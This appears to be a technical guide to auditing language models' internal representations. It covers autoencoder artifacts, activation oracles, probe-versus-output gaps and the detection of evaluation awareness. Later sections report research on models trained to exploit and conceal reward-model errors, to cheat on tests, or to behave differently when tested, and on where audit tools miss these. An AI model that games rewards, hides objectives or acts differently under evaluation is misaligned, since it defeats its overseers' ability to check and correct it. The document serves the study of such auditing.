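Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated concepts together. An invented example with their probabilities shows why. A model represents "loan" as (1, 0) and "mortgage" as (0, 1), so it keeps the two perfectly separate. Every mortgage is also a loan, so 10% of texts have the hidden state (1, 1). Another 30% concern other loans and have (1, 0), and the rest have (0, 0). The autoencoder has one feature, with a direction $u$ of length 1, and reconstructs $h$ as $(h \cdot u)\,u$. Its squared error on each text is

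$$\|h\|^2 - (h \cdot u)^2.$$

If $u$ is the pure "loan" direction, (1, 0), the error is 0 on other loans and 1 on mortgages, which averages 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 over all texts. Tilting $u$ to (0.957, 0.290) raises the error on other loans to 0.084 but cuts it to 0.445 on mortgages, and the average falls to 0.070. No direction gives a lower average, so training converges to this mixture. The feature has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with "mortgage", even though the model's own directions for "loan" and "mortgage" are perpendicular. If mortgages made up 30% of texts and other loans 10%, the best direction would be (0.763, 0.646), close to an even blend.

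In their experiments, a feature also picked up a negative amount of any concept that tended to occur when the feature's own concept was absent. A strong sparsity penalty prevented mixing only when the concepts were weakly and positively correlated.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 features, and continued training both it and a copy without them on the same text. If an old feature's direction had included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once a new feature represents the concept. In one case they added a single feature, which learned to track stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in that direction tracked "rel", an attribute used to link stylesheets to web pages. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero.

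### How a large dictionary misleads

Enlarging the dictionary worsens a different fault, in which a specific feature absorbs a more general one. For example, the hidden state for the word "short" contains one direction for "short" and another for "starts with S". If these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate features would each have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the same state with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours folding "starts with S" into the "short" feature and switching off the general "starts with S" feature on that word.

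Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B in *A is for Absorption* (2024). One feature was active on most tokens that start with S but silent on "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

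Absorption can make two concepts look more merged than they are, or hide a concept that the model does represent. When the "short" feature absorbs "starts with S", it partly points towards "starts with S", so the two features overlap more than the model's own concepts do. An auditor may also see that a "race" feature does not activate on "DeShawn" and wrongly conclude that the model does not represent race there, when a feature for the name has absorbed it.

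Feature splitting can also hide a merged concept. If a model used one direction for both senses of "black", a large dictionary might still learn one feature for "black" in texts about paint and another for "black" in texts about people, because the topics differ. Someone looking at the two features could then wrongly conclude that the model represents the two senses separately.

Since hedging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption in large ones, no size avoids both. Some newer autoencoders train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, which reduces absorption, but the small inner dictionaries hedge more. *Feature Hedging* improved results on most measures by giving the inner dictionaries less weight, but this did not eliminate either fault.

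The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half recur when researchers retrain it from different random starting weights, and features for rare concepts are the least stable. This is a problem when searching for unexpected merges, which are likely to involve rare concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In the first-letter task, no autoencoder feature performed as well as a linear probe. *Feature Hedging* also cites two studies in which autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, in one case even when the probes had very few training examples. These comparisons favor probes, which are trained on labels for the concept being tested. They are a good reason to use a probe for any concept an auditor can name, but they provide little evidence about how to find one that nobody has named.

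Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference in their mortgage study to particular features. Absorption and splitting may help explain why, though the model itself may also spread the information behind that difference over many directions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make the more basic objection that nobody has established how an autoencoder's features should relate to human concepts. They show that a model's final hidden state is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept given the text. Their method tries to undo this mixture, and they report better results than sparse autoencoders in tests that include 113 datasets. However, their derivation assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts apply, so it does not cover ambiguous uses of "black", where an auditor looking for merged senses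 would most need it.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to two models, such as a base model and its aligned version. Researchers run both on the same texts and train one encoder to turn each pair of hidden states into a single list of feature activities. Each model has its own decoder:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = D_{\text{base}}\,f + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{aligned}} = D_{\text{aligned}}\,f + b_{\text{aligned}}.$$

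Every feature therefore has one direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature probably represents something that only the aligned model uses.

To look for merging, an auditor can compare pairs of features within each model. If two features had a cosine similarity of 0.1 in the base model and 0.8 in the aligned one, alignment would seem to have brought those concepts together. The search covers every pair in the dictionary, so nobody has to suspect the pair beforehand. But a crosscoder also trains for accurate and sparse reconstruction, so hedging and absorption could distort its features too. (The two models can also be checkpoints from one training run.)

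### Models trained to read hidden states

Patchscopes and SelfIE have an ordinary model describe a hidden state. Researchers have since begun to train models for this job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its hidden states. They add a recorded state $v$ at a placeholder token after the second layer, scaled to the size of the state $h$ already there:

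$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were tasks of predicting the words just before or after the recorded states. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned models that were not used in their training. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

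An oracle can also compare two models. When the researchers gave it the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, it could identify that the fine-tuning was about risky financial advice, even though the prompt was innocuous.

An activation oracle's answers need checking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details, vagueness and text inversion as problems. In text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the original text and answers from that. This is a serious problem in a search for merged concepts, because an oracle that reconstructs "a tin of black paint" will report that "black" means the colour, whether or not the model had separated that sense from race.

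Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps filter out invented details. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Repetition cannot correct a mistake that the oracle makes every time. Extra training on narrow tasks never made their oracles outperform simple linear probes.

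A question such as "Is this about race?" also names the concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of the model together. The first copy turns a hidden state into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

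The method found an association that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian repeatedly, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

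The descriptions still contain many false details. Their broad themes are more reliable than their specifics, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. The descriptions also don't show how concepts are positioned relative to one another. The describing model starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may lack the distinction the auditor is looking for.

Editing a description may get around this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, rebuilt the model's internal state from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. The model then gave odd numbers more often. An auditor could change "the colour black" to "Black people" and compare the rebuilt states in the same way. If they were almost identical, that would be a reason to test the pair properly,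 though the model that rebuilds the states could also cause the similarity.

### Auditing games

Such tools are easiest to evaluate when someone already knows what the investigator should find. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore set up an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learnt from a fictional paper that reward models give such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed.

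Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with AI agents as investigators. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the objective without any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was a symptom, but none for errors in reward models, which were the cause. In earlier work, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fictional documents, but not with one trained without them. An autoencoder may therefore miss a merge if the concepts rarely appear in its training texts.

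The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the suspect model, whose weights already carried traces of the fictional paper. Its results also depended on the layer, since descriptions from versions trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Agents did well by searching the pretraining data alone, and adding the autoencoder's descriptions didn't help.

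*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to hidden states. It had another model generate varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but an activation oracle reached 14 and two prompting tools reached 15.

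Part of the problem was that the agents didn't recognise which features mattered. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents still asked generic coding questions. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the same features better.

These games are indirect evidence about merged concepts, because researchers trained the behaviours into the models, and narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces. A benchmark of models with deliberately merged pairs of concepts would test this more directly.

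### Telling a merge in the model from a merge in the tool

When one feature is active on two unrelated kinds of text, an auditor can work through these checks:

1. **Read weak examples as well as strong ones.** The texts that activate a feature most can make it look cleaner than it is. If both kinds of text share a word, the feature may represent only the word.
2. **Vary the dictionary size.** If larger dictionaries have separate features with well-separated directions, the small dictionary probably caused the merge. If the new directions nearly coincide, the large dictionary may have split one shared direction by topic.
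3. **Retrain from different starting weights.** A merge that appears in only one run is probably an accident of training.
4. **Add features and continue training.** Train an unchanged copy on the same text for comparison. If the suspect feature loses part of its direction to a new one, it was a mixture.
5. **Use a supervised probe.** The auditor can now name both concepts, so crossed texts are possible. If a probe separates the concepts in unfamiliar wordings and topics, the model still represents the distinction, whatever the autoencoder suggests.
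6. **Intervene.** Run the cross-steering test on the two concepts, with random directions of equal length as controls.

If the model itself merges two concepts, the merge should still appear after the dictionary is retrained or resized, and steering one concept should also affect the other. If steering affects both concepts but a probe can still separate them, they overlap only partly. If no probe can separate them either, the model may lack the distinction.

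## Deciding what a gap between probe and output means

A probe may separate two concepts cleanly in a model whose answers confuse them. This gap can arise from the model's threshold for answering yes, which affects its answers but not the AUC. AUC measures only how well a score ranks the examples, so a model could rank 1,000 examples almost perfectly and still answer yes to all of them. Researchers often conclude instead that the model contains knowledge that its answers don't express. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing models' knowledge to their training data, calls this an "expression gap" and describes it as a consistent finding of probing studies.

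### A cut-off in the wrong place

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid. In the other half, a single change, such as a negation or two swapped names, made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, even for logical structures that were absent from the probe's training data.

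The researchers then looked at the model's logit margin, the difference between the output scores (logits) of its two possible answers:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO}) = u \cdot h.$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the output vector for "YES" minus the one for "NO". A model that must choose between these two answers outputs "YES" whenever $m$ is above zero.

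The margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887 without any probe or training, so most of the information the probe could detect had reached the output scores. This information did not affect the answers because all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose, for example, that two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.3. The model outputs "YES" for all four. Subtracting 2.9 from each margin gives 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, which makes all four answers correct without changing the ranking.

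Villuri and colleagues made the same correction. They chose the number to subtract (about 2.93) using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same accuracy without labels by placing the cut-off at the median margin, which works if the auditor knows that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, mostly because the examples moved the average margin to nearly zero. However, the correction is specific to a prompt, and accuracy was as low as 63% when they reused it with other wordings of the question.

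The probe's remaining advantage over the margin may not reflect hidden knowledge, because the comparison favours the probe. It learns from labelled examples and can use any direction, while the margin uses only $u$. The advantage also nearly disappeared in larger models, falling from 0.076 to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. The probe was right on about 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the model's, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right.

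The probe's score also overstates how well it detects validity. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, because a changed conclusion can look odd by itself. Conclusions with swapped roles are a better test because they use the same words as the valid ones. The AUC on these was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model uses the premises.

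### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than guessing. The table gives an example of each. The concealed case is invented because they found no clear real example.

| Diagnosis | Example | Accuracy | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the scores rank the examples well, but the cut-off is wrong | Qwen3-0.6B on logic | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 | Moving the cut-off or adding worked examples |
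| Concealed: a probe finds the distinction, but the margin does not reflect it | Invented | 50% | 0.51 | 0.95 | An intervention on the hidden states |
| Absent: neither measure finds the distinction | Qwen3-0.6B on longer maze paths | 50% | 0.538 | 0.581 | Neither of these |

The maze task tested whether the method would report hidden knowledge where there was none. An ant starts at (0, 0) and follows a list of moves, such as "move 3 units left", and the model must say whether it ends at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone gave nothing away. The model again answered "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, neither the margin nor the probe did much better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that there was essentially nothing to find. (With 1,600 questions, 0.581 is a little higher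 than chance would usually produce, so a faint trace may remain.)

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than four fifths in the logic task. The paper's claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores therefore fits logic better than mazes. Villuri and colleagues also cite Gekhman and colleagues (2025), who scored answers to factual questions from both hidden states and output probabilities and found a relative gap of 40%. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of a hidden state's information survives into the output scores. The answer probably varies by task.

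A fourth pattern is easy to mistake for concealment. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for conclusions that followed and "A" for those that did not, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Reversing the answers would correct this, but moving the cut-off would not. An auditor should therefore look for AUCs far from 0.5 in either direction.

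"Concealed" is also too strong a word for what the measurements show. With any probe, the model may not use the detected information, or the probe may have combined pieces of information that the model never combined. Only an intervention could show that the model makes the judgment itself. "Absent" is too strong as well, since a probe that finds nothing may be reading the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probed six models at the last token of the prompt. The probe worked best at middle or late layers in five of them, but in Nemotron3-49B it was near chance everywhere except the first few layers.

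### Rechecking claims of hidden knowledge

The margin check makes a claim of hidden knowledge harder to support, because the probe must beat the model's own scores as well as its answers. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes only with written answers. The task was to judge whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of 920 requests, while the model's own answers, after four examples, were right for 68.0%.

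Classifiers that saw only the text of the requests scored 83.3% to 86.0%, so the best of them closed 18 of the 26 percentage points between the model's output and the probes. Like the probes, these classifiers had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had seen four. But the probes captured something beyond the wording, since they scored 60.5% on deliberately misleading requests and the text classifiers scored at most 38.6%.

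The gap was 18.5 points for the question about outside information but only 1.2 points for whether a request would change something. The prompt for the second question included a literal rule about which verbs count. The model may therefore have set some cut-offs in different places from the researchers. Fitting one correction per question to the model's output scores on the same 1,600 requests would test this. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probes and the prompts had different kinds of access, and that other prompts might bring out the same labels.

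*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) came closer to a margin check. It trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the model's choice, and concluded that models encode knowledge they fail to use. One of its measures compares the model's output probabilities with the first probe's. But a constant preference for option A would also make these probabilities differ, so the measure cannot distinguish a wrong cut-off from concealed knowledge.

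When a model writes a full sentence instead of choosing between two answers, there is no single margin to check. The alternative is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses visible features of the answer, such as length and format. In the earlier comparison by Villuri and colleagues, this classifier roughly matched hidden-state probes. The original labels marked an answer as correct if it contained certain keywords. Such labels partly describe an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them from wording alone. When two language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these more careful labels, the classifier clearly beat the probes on the 4B model (0.947 compared with 0.818).

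### Does the model register that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness means that a model internally represents that someone is testing it. Several 2026 studies suggest that a model's hidden states reveal this awareness better than its answers do.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models on 400 prompts, half from evaluations and half from deployment. In Llama 3.2 1B, a difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.873. When asked to classify the prompts, the model was right 50.8% of the time.

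Miscalibration could produce this gap, as it did in the logic task. Manek searched the written answers for keywords and reported no margins, so miscalibration remains possible. Only 60% of this model's answers contained a usable keyword, which suggests that it also struggled with the format. In Gemma 2 2B, the answers were at least as good a guide as the probe (accuracy 0.770, AUC 0.756).

The figure of 0.873 also comes from the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a similar probe on the same model and benchmark. The best layer was at about the same depth and gave a similar AUC (0.860), but the average over all layers was only 0.556. The peak seems real, but an auditor who had chosen a different layer in advance could easily have missed it.

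Nayan and colleagues also tested whether the internal signal survives changes that make the answers worse. They trained a logistic regression probe on the original prompts, then added text to other prompts from the same benchmark. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy of answers | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| Instructions to answer in a structured format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
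| A statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| The same statement and a passage about retraining | 0.338 | 0.991 |

They conclude that the changes destroy the model's answer but not its representation of the difference between evaluation and deployment. The added text suggests a simpler explanation. Two of the versions include a statement that the model is being tested, even in prompts that the benchmark still labels as deployment. With that statement alone, the model gave the "test" answer 42 percentage points more often, which is a reasonable response. The original wording was still in every prompt, so the probe could use the same cues as before, and a text-only classifier might have done just as well.

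A moved cut-off also seems to explain part of the shift towards "test", but it cannot explain all of it. If the margin still ranked the prompts correctly, a bad cut-off would normally lower accuracy only to 50%, but it fell to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues report only accuracy for these versions, so the margin still needs checking.

One experiment crossed exam-like and casual formats with evaluation and deployment contexts. Gemma 2 9B's own predictions had an AUC of 0.508 on these prompts, while the probe reached 0.718 at its best layer. This gap resembles concealment, but the probe averaged only 0.537 over all layers, so choosing the best layer may account for much of the difference.

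A more direct test requires knowing which prompts the model itself treats as evaluations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. They then built detectors on the original model, which had never learned the symbol, to predict from earlier hidden states when the symbol would appear. The median AUC across four benchmarks was 0.661 for the best linear probe, 0.632 for an activation oracle, and 0.717 for the best method, which translates hidden states into likely output words.

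Surface cues were a problem here too. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The symbol also covers only part of evaluation awareness. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from a general knowledge exam but only 5.0% of prompts from a test of harmful requests. A detector that correctly flagged safety tests could therefore score badly. Even so, the results are a reason to distrust these detectors on individual prompts.

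Better questions can sometimes reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, however, the newer model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Someone who only read the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. (Being asked may itself prompt the recognition, so the later answer does not prove that the model had recognised the test at the time.)

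### Which evidence should anchor an audit

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, argue that behaviour should come first. They define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D,$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like contexts and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in contexts that resemble deployment. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims a rate below 10% in deployment. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, $ED$ is −0.20 and the rate in deployment is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

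Vishwarupe and colleagues give two main reasons for putting behaviour first. The first is that safety claims are about what a model does, and the second is that outside auditors can measure behaviour without a developer's permission to look inside. A sign in the hidden states that a model recognises an evaluation does not show that it acts differently as a result. For example, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and found signs of evaluation recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured whether behaviour also differed between matched contexts, so Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the effect on claims based on the benchmark as undetermined.

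Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, want internal measures to be a formal class of evidence alongside behaviour. They are mainly concerned with claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Output tests cannot verify such a claim if the model hides the objective whenever it is tested. They propose that developers supply a linear probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores, including a probe AUC of at least 0.95. They accept that behavioural evidence is enough to verify limits on demographic bias.

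The simpler checks matter because the logic probe would pass the proposed minimum for probes even though its model answered "YES" to everything. Nayan and colleagues' probe would also pass, although it may have been detecting the prompts' wording. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this kind of problem and rely on agreement between the three kinds of evidence. Also requiring a margin check and a text-only classifier would make accidental agreement less likely. Without such checks, readers may trust internal evidence more than they should. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that supplying internal evidence changed what AI-assisted audit reports cited, and warns that citing evidence does not make it valid.

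Behavioural evidence depends on the auditor writing deployment-like prompts that the model does not recognise as tests. If the model recognises both the test prompts and the deployment-like prompts as tests, it may behave equally well on both, and the evaluation differential will be misleadingly close to zero. A reliable internal detector could expose this, but Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that auditors do not have one yet, so behaviour is the better evidence for now.

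Output scores reveal more than answers do and require less access than hidden states. They can also show bias when decisions are equal. Suppose a model rejects every applicant, but its margin for "accept" averages −2 for White applicants and −3 for Black applicants. If a more lenient prompt raised every margin by 2.5, the model would accept the average White applicant and reject the average Black one. The margins in the Bank of England's mortgage study showed no such gap.

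## When a strong or weak internal signal misleads

When a probe finds a signal that the model's output scores do not already show, the signal's size depends partly on how the model learned the concept and on which texts the auditor used. Size alone is therefore not a reliable reason for alarm or reassurance.

### Equal use, unequal size

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on tasks whose correct solutions they knew. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features of them. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The other 27 inputs were noise. The two features were independent and each had its own output, so neither mattered more to the task. By the end of training, the network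 reported both perfectly on new examples.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it.

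The order of learning caused part of the gap, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute an odd-or-even sum in many ways, which spreads the feature over several intermediate values. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished.

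Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. If language models behave similarly, a concept that concerns a small group may have a weak signal just because it seldom appeared in the training text, even if the model relies on it fully.

That extrapolates from very small networks and artificial tasks, and the pattern had exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In the simplest networks, dropout, a common training technique, sometimes gave the hard feature a slight advantage. An auditor therefore cannot correct for these effects with a fixed formula.

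### Similarity scores follow the largest signal

Unequal signal sizes can mislead an audit. For example, in a hidden state with two numbers, an easy feature might set the first to 3 or −3 and a hard feature might set the second to 1 or −1. If the output layer multiplies the second number by 3, both features affect their outputs equally, but the easy feature still accounts for 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

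The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the states (3, 1) and (3, −1), which differ in the hard feature, and −0.8 between (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which differ in the easy feature. An auditor who compared whole hidden states might conclude that the model had nearly merged the two values of the hard feature, although the model never confuses them. Comparing concept directions avoids this mistake, because the directions for the two features are perpendicular.

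Signal strength can also mislead researchers when they compare whole networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's hidden states for every pair of inputs, then correlates those distances with another network's. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy ones. Comparing a base model with its aligned version this way could therefore miss a change in a weakly represented concept.

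Small signals can also be easy to exploit. In the toy case, changing the hard feature from −1 to 1 takes a push of 2, while changing the easy one from −3 to 3 takes a push of 6. In the trained network, adding or subtracting a feature's difference vector could flip every answer about that feature without affecting answers about the other feature, and the hard feature needed a much smaller push. So the small size of the racial difference in the mortgage study was not enough to determine whether that difference mattered.

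Search tools are also biased toward large signals. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variation in the network's hidden states, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias because they minimise squared reconstruction error, and capturing large signals reduces that error most. The 2025 follow-up warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study whatever is easiest to see. Interventions only partly solve this, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for a strong signal.

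Signal strength still matters. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the networks' hidden states, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A CV screener built on a model's hidden states could likewise rely on the strongest signal available, even if that signal is demographic.

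A signal can be harmful even if its AUC is modest. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found directions for seven biases, including the tendency to agree with the user. On datasets not used in training, their average AUC was only 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, but steering with them still changed which answers the models chose.

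### A perfect score on marked texts

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, showed how much a probe's score depends on the texts used. They trained linear probes on six models, mostly older ones such as GPT-2 and BERT, to tell which of two groups a sentence mentioned, such as Christians or Muslims. They tested gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, as in "The man works as a nurse", the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

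They then used 300 sentences of which only 30% named a group. The others said "person" or "individual", and the researchers gave them random labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. (The paper elsewhere contrasts 1.0 with a range of 0.55 to 0.75. The 0.55 comes from its example of an audit with only 100 sentences and fewer markers.)

Their purity law gives the highest AUC that any probe could reach on such a mixture. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that name a group, and let $s$ be the distance between the two groups' average hidden states, measured in standard deviations along the most informative direction. If the unmarked texts lie halfway between the groups, then

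$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. AUC compares one random text from each group, and the three terms cover the cases where both texts are marked, only one is, and neither is. In the last case the probe can only guess.

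With a separation of 8 and 30% of texts marked, the two values of $\Phi$ are about 1.000 and 0.998. The result is

$$0.09 \times 1.000 + 0.42 \times 0.998 + 0.49 \times 0.5 = 0.754.$$

The measured scores were a little lower because a probe trained on a few hundred texts does not find the best possible direction.

The perfect scores are little help in comparing the models, because any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. GPT-2 XL on age, with a separation of 40, gets the same score as Qwen2.5-7B on gender, with a separation of 8. The scores also aren't evidence of bias, just as telling names apart wasn't evidence of bias in the mortgage study.

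No probe can predict a random label, and 70% of the labels were random, so the lower scores do not show that the models encode less information about gender, either. Hai and Li emphasise that the formula predicts the AUC at every level of $\alpha$ from one measured separation, with a median error of 0.015. This match mainly confirms the effect of mixing in random labels, because above a separation of about 6.6 the formula gives almost the same curve whatever the separation is.

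Their second use of the gender probe is more relevant to bias. They had trained it only on sentences that mentioned gender, and they applied it to 160 sentences that described people in 16 occupations without mentioning gender. The probe separated stereotypically male occupations, such as mechanic, from stereotypically female ones, such as nurse, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. The models' hidden states for "the person works as a mechanic" therefore lean male.

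A probe trained directly on these unmarked sentences scored 1.000, but that result is much weaker evidence because the researchers kept whole sentence templates out of training but not whole occupations. The probe could have memorised a label for each of the 16 occupations, which is the kind of memorising that control tasks expose.

### How many texts a null result needs

Even when there is nothing to find, the AUC on a finite set of texts will rarely be exactly 0.5. With $n_+$ texts from one group and $n_-$ from the other, its standard deviation is

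$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}.$$

With 50 texts from each group and no real signal, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm should report a signal only if the AUC is above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true AUC must be about 0.5 + 2.487 × 0.058 = 0.644. The AUC of 0.55 in Hai and Li's example is less than one standard deviation above chance, so an auditor could not use it to tell a model with a signal from one without.

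With a separation of 8, the purity law gives an AUC of 0.644 when about 16% of the texts are marked. Hai and Li also give a shorter formula for this minimum share:

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(1.645 + 0.842)}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

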